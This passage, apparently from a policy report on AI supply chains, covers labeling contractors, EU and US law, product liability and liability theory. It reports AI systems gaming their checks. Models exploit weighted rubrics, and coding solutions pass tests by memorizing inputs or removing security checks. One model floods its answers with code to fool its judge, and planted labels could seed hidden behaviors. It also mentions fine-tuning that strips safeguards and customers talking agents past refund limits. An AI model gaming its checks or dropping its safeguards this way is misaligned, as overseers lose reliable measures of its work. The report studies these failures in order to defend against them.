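An accuracy guarantee therefore offers little protection against poisoning. A contractor could promise 98% accuracy and meet that guarantee while delivering 300 planted labels. If the client checked a random 200 of the 100,000 labels, it would have only a 45% chance of seeing any of the planted ones, and a single bad label looks like an ordinary mistake. A contractor can protect the dataset better by limiting how much of it any one person produces, assigning items at random, and recording who made each label.

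### Grading criteria and practice environments

Many labs now also buy tools that grade the model automatically during training. One is the rubric, a list of weighted criteria that another model uses to score answers. Another is the practice environment, such as a copy of a software project with a bug, where the model earns a reward if its fix passes a set of tests. A flaw in either can do more damage than one wrong preference label, because the same flawed grader is used every time the model attempts the task.

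A rubric's score is the weight of the criteria that an answer meets, divided by the total weight. Here is an invented rubric for the ibuprofen question, with the points that two answers would earn:

| Criterion | Weight | Long answer with a false claim | Short, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Advises asking a pharmacist | 3 | 3 | 3 |
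| Mentions paracetamol as an alternative | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Makes no false claim | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 8 |

The long answer scores higher even if it wrongly tells the customer that the risk disappears when she takes the two medicines an hour apart. The grader has applied the rubric correctly, but the rubric gives 90% of its weight to things an answer should include and almost none to penalizing errors.

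This imbalance is common. In a Scale AI study, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in a public collection of rubrics rewarded including something. In a second set, written by doctors, the share was 76.1%. The researchers trained a small model on medical questions, using rubrics from the first collection and a strong grader, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the untrained version. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when not given them. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

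The researchers measured the share of the model's newly earned credits during training that all three stronger judges rejected. With a weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The exact figures are uncertain because the study used AI judges and one training run per setup, but Scale AI sells training data and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults of rubrics.

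Practice environments fail when their tests accept a wrong solution. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and gone into the training data for a coding model. For each one, an AI-written program compared the solution's behavior with that of the correct fix, and another model reviewed the differences. By this count, 6.9% of the solutions were wrong, as were 5.4% in a second dataset. One solution recognized the test's random inputs and returned answers from a prepared table. Another removed security checks from a login system. No person reviewed the cases, and a check by a second AI reviewer gave a possible range of 6.4% to 10.5% for the first dataset.

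Flaws also become easier to find as models improve. When Rajan asked two Claude models to cheat on 49 coding tasks, the older one succeeded on 22.4% and the newer one averaged 57.8%. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports a similar audit of 1,860 tasks, in which three leading models found a way to cheat on 409 (22%). A contractor that certified an environment last year should therefore test it again with the strongest model available.

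Models sometimes find such flaws on their own. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a test of AI assistants, reports that a model trained with the test's automatic checker learned to fill its messages with elaborate code, which confused the AI judge into passing them. Adding a simple style check stopped this. Rajan cites earlier research in which models that learned to cheat in coding environments went on to misbehave in other ways, so the harm may extend beyond the original task.

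The contractor can find many of these faults before delivery. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends testing a checker with varied wrong answers and fixing it before training starts. *RubricArmor* (2026) applies the same idea to rubrics. Most other remedies act during training. Repairs take skilled labor. Rajan reports that the maintainers of one coding benchmark repaired or retired 480 of 731 tasks in 404 engineer-hours, about 50 minutes per task. AI can write the new tests, but 61.9% of those in Rajan's experiment rejected the correct solution, so someone has to run each test before trusting it.

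### The Mercor breach

Labeling contractors also have to keep their data safe. Mercor, the broker of professional labelers, works for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, among others. In March 2026, hackers broke into its systems through a piece of free software.

The attack passed through several suppliers. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that a group called TeamPCP first compromised Trivy, a security scanner, and obtained the credentials of a maintainer of LiteLLM, a widely used library that connects programs to AI services. The group then published two versions of LiteLLM containing code that stole passwords and keys. The Next Web reports that these versions were available for about 40 minutes, while Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026) reports that they were available for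 some hours. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide*, an AI-written summary, reports that more than 2,500 organizations were affected.

Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to workers on June 25, confirms that an intruder had access to some of the company's systems from March 24 to 30 and downloaded personal information. The Next Web dates the malicious release to March 27, which cannot be right if that release let the intruder in on March 24. Mercor's dates are more reliable because they come from a completed investigation.

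The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data, a figure Mercor had not confirmed when TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* appeared. According to The Next Web, court filings and the hackers' claims describe source code, a user database, and about three terabytes of interview videos and identity documents. The data may include the names and Social Security numbers of more than 40,000 people.

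The labs worried most about the exposure of their training methods. A contractor holds its clients' labeling instructions and data selection criteria, and Mercor held them for several rival labs at once. Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. OpenAI investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data but kept its projects running. Anthropic had made no public comment by April 4. Instructions for safety work are especially sensitive because they could help an attacker find requests that a model has not learned to refuse.

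Mercor emailed its workers about the incident in early April, within about two weeks of the break-in. It sent the detailed notice, with two years of free credit monitoring, twelve weeks after the intruder's access ended. By April 23 the company faced at least seven class-action lawsuits, according to OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026), another AI-written summary. The plaintiffs also object to the company collecting biometric data and computer screenshots at all, which is a reasonable complaint because hackers cannot steal screenshots that a contractor has already deleted.

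Mercor's notice describes only the downloading of data. An intruder who can also change files is more dangerous, because a few hundred altered labels might be enough to plant a hidden behavior in a model. After any break-in, clients should check that the data they received matches what the raters produced. They can do this only if the contractor kept records that the intruder could not alter.

### A contractor's controls and what they cost

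| Control | Problem it addresses | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden test questions | Guessing and carelessness | About 2% more items | Questions with no clear answer |
| Repeated items | Unstable judgments | 5–10% more labels | Errors that a rater makes every time |
| Rater screening | Missing expertise, borrowed accounts | Paid tests, identity data to protect | Later use of chatbots |
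| Adjudication by an expert | Disputes between raters | Can double the budget | Errors that raters share |
| Provenance records | Tracing and removing bad work | Storage and privacy safeguards | Nothing is detected without analysis |
| Access limits | Theft and tampering | Slower work, later software updates | Insiders with legitimate access |
| Notice to clients | Continued use of bad data | Possible loss of business | Problems nobody has found |

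A contractor can mix test questions with known answers into ordinary work. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) proposes using them to motivate raters as well as monitor them. Short tests fail many good raters. If the pass mark is 8 out of 10 two-way questions, a good rater who is right 80% of the time will fail about a third of the time. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 28, about 96% of such raters pass, and fewer than 1% of guessers do. Adding 40 questions to 2,000 items increases the work by 2%. Test questions work better for checkable facts, such as drug interactions, than for matters of taste.

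Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each rater 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 others in between. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. Adding reworded versions of some items raises the extra cost to between 15% and 25%, and a full study with interviews and retests raises it to 50% or more. Simple repetition, the cheapest option, should be routine for any safety dataset.

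**Screening.** Personal traits predict little, so a paid trial on the actual task is the best screen. A medical project also needs proof of qualifications. The contractor can verify a license, record that it did so, and delete the copy, so that less personal data can be stolen.

Suppose two raters each label the same 10,000 items at 50 cents per label, for a total of $10,000. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, the two raters chose opposite answers on about 19% of items. At that rate, sending the 1,900 disputes to an expert at $5 each would add $9,500. A contractor can save money by adjudicating only disputes about facts or safety. Where raters disagree because their values differ, the contractor should deliver both answers, because forcing a single verdict discards information.

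**Provenance.** For each label, the contractor should record a coded rater number, the time spent and the version of the instructions. If it learns that one rater used a chatbot, it can remove that person's labels instead of discarding the whole batch. The contractor and the client can detect later changes to a file if both keep its digital fingerprint. The records are personal data, so the list that links codes to names should be kept in a separate system.

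Raters should see only their current task, and one client's files should not be accessible from another client's project. A contractor could also wait a few days before installing new versions of outside software. That delay would probably have protected Mercor, because LiteLLM's maintainers quickly removed the malicious versions. Waiting also delays security fixes, so urgent ones need an exception.

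Contracts should set a deadline for reporting quality failures as well as break-ins, and flow-down clauses should extend it to subcontractors. Meta's pause shows why a contractor may hesitate to report a failure. A client can encourage reporting by promising not to end a contract over a problem that the contractor found and reported quickly.

### Checks that only the lab can run

The contractor never sees the finished reward model or the training run, so it cannot measure the effect of its errors. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) argues that ordinary quality controls are hard to apply to preference data. One reason, according to the work on golden questions, is that nobody knows exactly how label quality affects the final model. A lab can measure the effect of a contractor's batch by training one reward model with it and one without, then comparing their choices on questions that experts have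 answered.

Only the lab can watch for reward hacking as it develops. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used two judges, the one used in training and a stronger one, to grade the model's answers every 20 training steps. A growing gap between their scores means that the model is learning to exploit the training judge, while a constant gap may only mean that one judge is stricter.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a way to detect stalled improvement without a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared the probability it assigned to those answers with and without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric. Under a weak grader, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, around when the stronger judges' scores stopped improving, while the official score kept rising. The test requires the model's internal probabilities, which labs do not normally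 give to contractors.

The lab also has to look for planted behavior in the finished model, and it is the only party that can compare data from all its contractors. If one person works for three of them under different names, all three may miss it. The lab usually writes the instructions, and if it tells raters to reward a confident tone, a contractor can pass every test of accuracy and agreement and still deliver the wrong data.

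Labs should send contractors examples of the labels, rubrics and environments that caused problems, even though this would reveal a little about the labs' training methods. A contractor that hears only "quality was low" cannot tell whether to retrain its raters, replace its test questions or ask for better instructions.

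## When does a company that builds on another's model take on safety duties?

Even a model trained on correctly labeled data can cause harm in a product that an integrator builds on it. In the European Union, an integrator's duties depend mostly on the product's purpose, and much less on how much the integrator has changed the model. In the United States, the new state laws on frontier AI do not cover integrators, whose duties come from older consumer, sector-specific and liability laws.

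### Who counts as the provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act distinguishes trained AI models, such as GPT or Claude, from AI systems, which are the finished applications built around them. The company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name is the system's provider, as distinct from the deployer that uses it.

The EU AI Act puts the heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as AI that ranks job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or serves as a safety component in a medical device. These providers must manage the system's risks, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and show before the sale that it meets the requirements (conformity assessment). *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) gives the example of a software firm that builds a general-purpose model into a tool for screening job applicants, which makes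 the firm a provider from the start.

Article 25 covers companies that take over a finished system from someone else. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of these cases:

- It puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market. A contract can divide the obligations differently.
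- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the original provider did not plan for in its conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose.
- It changes the purpose of an ordinary system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

A company can change a system's purpose without any technical work. Suppose a staffing agency licenses a general chatbot to answer employees' questions about vacation rules, and a manager then starts pasting in résumés and asking which five applicants to interview. The agency has probably become the provider of a high-risk system.

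The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it has to help the new provider. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 specified that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The obligation does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. A software company can do that with one sentence in its terms, and cautious companies will. This is fair to a seller that never wanted its chatbot to choose job applicants, but the staffing agency would then have a provider's duties and no right to the documents it needs to fulfill them. Its only safe course would be to stop ranking applicants with the chatbot.

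Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the suppliers of its models, tools, services and components. The agreement sets out the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose model.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains why these agreements are hard to make. An integrator often reaches a model through a cloud company, so it has a contract with that company but not with the model's maker. An AI agent, which chooses its own steps and uses outside tools, may also select a web service while it is running, and the service's owner may never learn that a high-risk system is using it. Many such services are free to use but not open-source,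 so the exemption does not clearly cover them.

Schnurr also warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk products, including valuable medical ones, if their obligations are vague or excessive. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which all have an interest in light obligations, supported or contributed to the project, but the contractual problem is real. An integrator can avoid part of it by limiting its agent to a fixed list of services whose owners have agreed to terms.

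### What deployers owe, and from when

Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties of companies that use high-risk systems. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. They must also check that any input data they control is relevant and representative, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using such a system in the workplace, and people have a right to know when one helps make a decision about them.

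If a deployer has reason to believe that a system is dangerous even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities. After a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. The provider generally has 15 days to file its own report, or 10 if someone has died. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes these reports as an early warning system. Telling the provider first makes sense because it can check whether other customers have the same fault. But Article 26 of the AI Act does not mention the maker of the underlying model, so an integrator that wants a reporting route to the model maker has to put one in its contract.

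None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the law that amended the AI Act in July, postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Makers of general-purpose models document them for integrators | August 2, 2025 |
| People must know when they are dealing with an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
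| Ban on systems that make non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply with the corresponding rule. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The delay spares integrators from guessing what counts as compliance, but an applicant rejected by faulty software in mid-2027 will not have the Act's high-risk protections.

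The deepfake ban already affects some integrators. It covers systems that people can foreseeably and repeatedly use to make the banned images, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A small firm that builds a photo-editing app on someone else's image model is the app's provider, so it must make sure the safeguards work in the finished product, even if the model's maker also filters requests.

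### One-third of the original training

An integrator that fine-tunes a general-purpose model may also become the provider of a new model. Providers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a compute threshold for becoming a provider. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the compute used to train the original.

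For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An integrator that fine-tunes the model on its own customer records might use 10²¹ operations, about 1/3,000 of the threshold. On Nvidia H200 chips at 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour, that run would cost about $1,400, while reaching the threshold would cost about $4.7 million.

According to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a company that cannot learn or estimate how many operations it took to train the original model uses a threshold of one-third of 10²⁵ for the most capable models, which the Act says pose "systemic risk", and one-third of 10²³ for others. This can make the test stricter. If a model actually took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁶, but a company that cannot estimate this has to use one 30 times lower.

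Even a company that takes on duties by modifying a model only has to document its changes and the new training data. If it has modified one of the most capable models, it also has to notify the European Commission within two weeks. The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

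The test is easy to apply because a company can estimate its compute before it starts, but compute is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. They also found that fine-tuning on harmless data could weaken a model's safeguards. An integrator that trains a chatbot on polite, helpful customer emails may therefore make it more likely to help with dangerous requests.

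*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, describes a related gap. When a modification stays below the threshold, the guidelines suggest that the original maker remains responsible for the model's compliance. There may then be nobody who updates the documentation, although fine-tuning on new data can change a model's biases and risks. Orrick sees a likely exception when a company puts the modified model on the market under its own name or trademark.

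The gap does not extend to high-risk systems. The provider of a hiring tool has to test and document the whole system, however little compute it used for fine-tuning. The gap matters more for ordinary chatbots and assistants, where the law may not require anyone to check how fine-tuning changed the model.

### The American state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 impose safety duties on large frontier developers. The California law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect at the start of 2027. California defines a large frontier developer as a company with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A retailer with $50 billion in sales that fine-tunes another company's model with 10²¹ operations would not meet this definition, because it uses only 1/100,000 of the threshold compute.

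The laws also target a different kind of harm. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as risks of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gives one customer dangerous medical advice falls far below that threshold. Integrators benefit indirectly, because frontier developers must also publish each new model's intended uses and restrictions.

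Integrators are subject to the same laws as other businesses. Federal and state consumer law forbids unfair and deceptive practices, whether a salesperson or a chatbot misleads the customer. Employment and lending laws prohibit discrimination, including discrimination by software. An injured person can also sue for negligence.

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in such lawsuits that the AI caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. The foreseeability argument could be strong. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst's view that many AI errors are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable. An integrator that has tested its product and recorded the failures will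 find it harder to call them unforeseeable, so a careless company has some advantage unless courts ask what reasonable testing would have found.

A Canadian case shows how a court may treat the "autonomous AI" defense without a special statute. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a discounted fare after his trip. In 2024 a British Columbia tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements and ordered the airline to compensate him. Whether a deployer like Air Canada can recover the money from the integrator or the model maker depends mostly on their contracts.

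### European product liability from December 9, 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. Lawyers disagreed over whether the earlier rules, from 1985, covered software. The new directive defines software, including AI, as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

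The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the final product defective and the product's manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration. Digital services can count as components. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot tells a customer that two medicines are safe together and she ends up in the hospital. She could sue the integrator as the chatbot's manufacturer. If a defect in the model caused the error, she could also sue the model's maker. When several companies are liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them, and they must divide the cost among themselves. Their contracts with one another cannot reduce her rights.

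The model's maker has a defense if the fault lies in the final product's design or in instructions from that product's manufacturer. For example, the maker could use this defense if the integrator told the model to leave out warnings to keep its answers short. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it to others is liable as a manufacturer.

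The directive also gives companies a reason to keep records. A court can order a defendant to disclose evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. Courts can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows the defect or link is likely.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so a customer who loses a refund or a job applicant whom software rejects cannot claim under it. Under its preamble, information is not a product, so a defendant may also argue that a chatbot's wrong answer is mere information, like an error in an e-book. The better view is that the defect lies in the software that produces dangerous answers, but European courts have not yet decided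 this.

### Why testing the parts is not enough

These rules often require someone to identify which component of a product failed. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that some failures do not belong to any one component. They call the way components affect one another a cascade. In an AI product, the components include the model, its standing instructions, retrieved documents, safety filters, stored user information and tools.

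In one example, a company runs a mental health chatbot for its staff. An employee types "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined text as a sign that she is in crisis. The company's software selects a crisis plan, and a language model writes a reply that follows it. Although each component does roughly what its designer intended, the company ends up with a formal report on a high-priority case because of one remark about a stressful day.

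Some faults in a sequence simply add up. If five components each handle 98% of cases correctly and their errors are independent, the product handles only about 90% correctly:

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90.

An integrator could predict this from separate tests of the five parts, but not the crisis report, because that fault appeared only when one component's output became another's input.

Neumann and Singh find that most current testing covers either the model or the finished application. Tests of the model do not include the components integrators add. Tests of the application may reveal a bad result without showing what produced it, and they miss paths the testers did not think to try. Neumann and Singh recommend following data from one component to the next and testing different configurations. Their paper includes no experiments, so it does not show how often cascades cause harm or how much their method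 would catch.

*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) presents mathematical results and experiments. In one case study, a company sells a hiring tool that uses other companies' models to read and interpret résumés. If a law requires the company to explain each recommendation, it has to build the explanation from those its suppliers provide. The researchers found that these explanations become less accurate as the supply chain gets longer or wider, so an employer could give a rejected applicant a reason that does not match what the system did.

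In their second case study, the base model maker's choice of whether to train for certain standards of fairness between groups changed the trade-off between fairness and accuracy for companies that later fine-tuned the model. The researchers stress that this is no reason to ignore fairness early on, because ignoring it also has consequences downstream. They add that an integrator sometimes cannot reverse an upstream decision, and that an update to a base model may break products built on it. Both studies suggest that the integrator has to test the assembled product, and retest it whenever a supplier changes something.

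### A customer-service agent that can issue refunds

Suppose an online retailer handles complaints with an AI agent that an integrator built on a frontier developer's model. The agent can read orders, look up the retailer's policy and send refunds. It is not high-risk under the AI Act, so the Act's main rule for it is that customers must know they are dealing with AI. Most of the duties below therefore depend on contracts and good practice. The agent would become high-risk if the retailer also let it decide which customers may pay in installments, because assessing creditworthiness is a high-risk use.

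| Task | Retailer | Integrator | Model maker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Supplies real past complaints | Tests the whole agent before launch and after every change | Tests the model on its own |
| Permissions | Decides the refund limits | Builds them into the payment software | None |
| Logs | Keeps them and controls access | Records every step the agent takes | Records requests to the model |
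| Incidents | Notices bad refunds and tells the integrator | Finds the cause and tells the model maker | Fixes model faults and warns other integrators |

Reed and colleagues distinguish between choosing a goal, which only the human user does, and choosing the means, which an agent does itself. An agent whose goal is to leave customers satisfied may find that refunding everyone is the easiest means. The integrator should not rely on an instruction such as "never refund more than €50", because a persuasive customer may get the model to ignore it. The payment software should reject any refund above €50 or above the original price, and any payment to a card other than the one the customer used. A person can approve exceptions.

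Only the integrator has access to all the parts of an agent, so it has to test them together. Suppose a retailer's refund agent uses a policy database that still contains last year's holiday rule, which allowed returns for 60 days instead of 30. The model reads the rule correctly and the payment software sends a permitted amount, so separate tests of each part would pass, but the retailer would pay refunds it does not owe. Testing the whole agent with a real complaint made 45 days after purchase would reveal the error.

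The integrator also needs enough tests. If 3,000 realistic test conversations produce no wrong refund, it can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 0.1%:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

With 2,000 requests a day, a 0.1% error rate would mean two wrong refunds, costing up to €100 in total. Deliberate fraud could cost far more, because people who find a trick will repeat it and share it. Five hundred successful attempts at €50 each would cost €25,000 in a day. The integrator should therefore set a daily limit on unusual refunds, perhaps €2,000, after which the agent stops and people take over.

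A useful log records the customer's message, the documents the agent retrieved, the version of the model, each refund request and whether a person approved it. The AI Act requires logs from high-risk systems to be kept for at least six months, which is a reasonable minimum here too. The logs contain personal data, so the retailer should restrict who can read them and delete them on schedule.

Suppose the share of complaints that end in a refund rises from 4% to 6% in one week. The retailer notices first because it sees the payments. The integrator then reruns some of the logged conversations with the previous version of the model. If the extra refunds disappear, the model update is the likely cause, and the integrator should send the model maker an example without any customer data. If the extra refunds persist, the integrator should look for the fault in its own instructions, database or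 tools.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues distinguish between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating the people affected and preventing it in the future. The retailer can switch off the agent and pay a customer whose valid claim the agent refused. The integrator can correct its product. But if the fault is in the model, only the model maker can prevent the harm in every other product that uses the same version.

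EU law requires makers of general-purpose models to give integrators certain documents without waiting for a request. According to the European Commission's FAQ, these documents cover the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical specifications, instructions for integration, and information about the training and testing data. Makers of open-source models may be exempt, unless the model is among the most capable.

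The integrator of the refund agent needs to know how often the model obeys instructions hidden in an email or document, and how the model behaves when it can spend money. It also needs advance notice of updates, the option to keep the old version while it tests the new one, and a contact for urgent problems. Article 25's new list of failure modes and testing access would cover some of this, but only for high-risk systems.

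A small integrator has little power to negotiate such terms with a frontier developer, so developers should offer them to every business customer. Neumann and Singh warn that publishing the details of safety instructions could help attackers. A developer can publish general failure rates and share sensitive details only with integrators that agree to keep them secret.

### Should integrators owe more?

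BSA, a trade association of business software companies, argues that each company's duties should fit its role. *Unpacking the AI Stack*, its April 2025 article, gives the example of a retailer's chatbot that explains the refund policy. The integrator may adjust a model to understand the retailer's business, but it did not train the model and lacks the original developer's information and ability to fix problems. BSA adds that many integrators are small or medium-sized companies, and that broad obligations would discourage them from offering new AI features.

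BSA asked for a high threshold, so that routine fine-tuning would not make an integrator a model provider, and for duties proportionate to the change. The Commission's guidelines, published three months later, included both. But the Commission chose a compute threshold, and BSA had opposed thresholds based on compute or money because they "do not map to actual risks". BSA also wanted companies that only build a modified model into their own software, and do not sell it separately, to be exempt from a model provider's duties. It accepted that integrators should protect data, maintain cybersecurity and pass on relevant, non-sensitive information about their changes to the next company.

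The critics' reply starts from the same principle. Reed and colleagues would match each company's duties to what it contributed, knew and could prevent, and by that standard the integrator of the refund agent has a great deal of responsibility. It adapted the model to the setting where harm can occur, connected the tools and the database, and built in the limits. Teichmann also bases responsibility on benefit, and the integrator profits from selling the product.

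BSA is right that an integrator should not have to document a training run it never saw. Its objection to compute thresholds is also sound, but that objection supports more duties for some integrators as well as fewer for others. Under the one-third test, a company could become a model provider by spending $5 million to train a model on harmless translation data, while another could remove a model's safeguards for 20 cents and take on no duties under the test.

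A better trigger for safety duties would be any fine-tuning of a model that the public will use. After each round of fine-tuning, the integrator would rerun a standard set of safety tests, compare the results with the original model's and pass them to the next company in the supply chain. The model maker could supply the tests, since it already has them, and could run them automatically when the fine-tuning happens on its own servers. The integrator would then mostly need to read the results and decide whether the product is still safe to sell.

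## Where in the chain do interventions work best?

Having the model maker supply the safety tests for fine-tuned models divides the work according to cost. Legal scholars have more general methods for dividing duties, and two of them suit AI supply chains. One identifies the party that can avoid a harm at the lowest cost, and the other determines when a firm should be held responsible for wrongdoing it could have blocked.

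### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place the cost of an accident on the party that could have avoided it most cheaply, now often called the least-cost avoider. Suppose a pharmacy chatbot's wrong answers about drug interactions would cause €100,000 of harm a year. The model maker could prevent them by retraining the model for €200,000, the pharmacy could have a pharmacist check every answer for €60,000, and the integrator could connect the chatbot to a current list of interactions for €5,000. If the integrator has to pay for the harm, it will choose the €5,000 fix, and nobody else needs to spend money.

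Courts rarely have such figures. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972) proposed the easier question of who is best placed to compare the cost of the harm with the cost of preventing it and then act on the answer. This is close to the test of knowledge and power that Reed and colleagues apply to AI.

Someone who does harm on purpose is usually the least-cost avoider, because they only have to stop. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, give the example of a deepfake sex video. The uploader can simply not post it, while a social media company has to pay for software or staff to find and remove it. But liability deters only people whom a court can identify, reach and make pay. Many malicious users are anonymous, live abroad or have little money, so Spier and Van Loo argue for holding the platform liable as well.

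They also distinguish between a platform's users and bystanders. A platform has some commercial reason to protect its users, who may leave if they feel unsafe, but little reason to protect people who never signed up. Many of the most serious AI dangers fall on bystanders. If a criminal uses rented chips to attack a hospital, the hospital is not the cloud company's customer, so it cannot take its business elsewhere. An integrator's customers can leave a bad product only if they can tell it is bad, which someone asking about ibuprofen usually can't.

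### When should a gatekeeper be liable?

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, studied parties that are not the main authors or beneficiaries of misconduct but might be able to prevent it, such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. Gatekeeper liability penalizes them if they fail to withhold their support. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set for it. In plain words, they are:

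- The misconduct is serious, and no practical penalty on the wrongdoer would deter it.
- The gatekeepers do not have enough reason of their own to prevent it.
- The gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, even if the wrongdoer would rather deal with someone else.
- The law can get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the cost to innocent third parties, such as honest clients who have to answer more questions.

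The first two conditions determine whether a gatekeeper's duty is necessary. The other two, together with Calabresi's idea and the cost to third parties, suggest five tests for comparing points in a supply chain: what the actor knows, what it can stop, how many actors must comply, how easily a wrongdoer can avoid them, and who bears the cost of mistakes.

Kraakman's work also helps in choosing the kind of duty. A "bouncer" turns people away on simple criteria, a "whistleblower" alerts the authorities, and a "chaperone" monitors and influences a client over a long relationship. A chip seller often deals with a buyer only at the time of the order, so it can be a bouncer but hardly a chaperone. A compute provider sees its customer's usage every day, so it can also be a whistleblower. A model maker that gives verified security specialists access to sensitive models and monitors their use comes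 closest to a chaperone.

### Four dangers compared

Duties aimed at carelessness do some good as soon as a few firms follow them, while duties aimed at deliberate evasion may achieve little until nearly all firms do. If 90 out of 100 integrators test their products properly, most customers get a tested product. But if 90 out of 100 compute providers check their customers, a determined evader can rent from one of the other ten.

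| Test | Hidden large-scale training | Misuse of a released model | Corrupted or careless training data | Failure in a particular use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-placed actor | Compute provider | Company that runs the model; for downloads, the developer before release | Labeling contractor and lab together | Integrator, then deployer |
| What it knows | Size and length of the run | Text of the requests | Contractor: who made each label. Lab: effect on the model | The product's purpose and most of its parts |
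| What it can stop | The whole run | A request or an account, but no downloaded copy | A bad batch, before training | The launch or a risky feature |
| How many must comply | Nearly every provider with enough chips | Nearly every developer of a comparable model | One lab and its contractors | Each integrator, for its own customers |
| How someone gets around it | Own chips, foreign clouds, smaller or split runs | Downloadable models, borrowed accounts | Planted text on public websites | Use of a general chatbot instead of a tested product |
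| Who pays for mistakes | Honest customers whose runs stop | Honest users with sensitive work | Raters who lose pay | The product's users |

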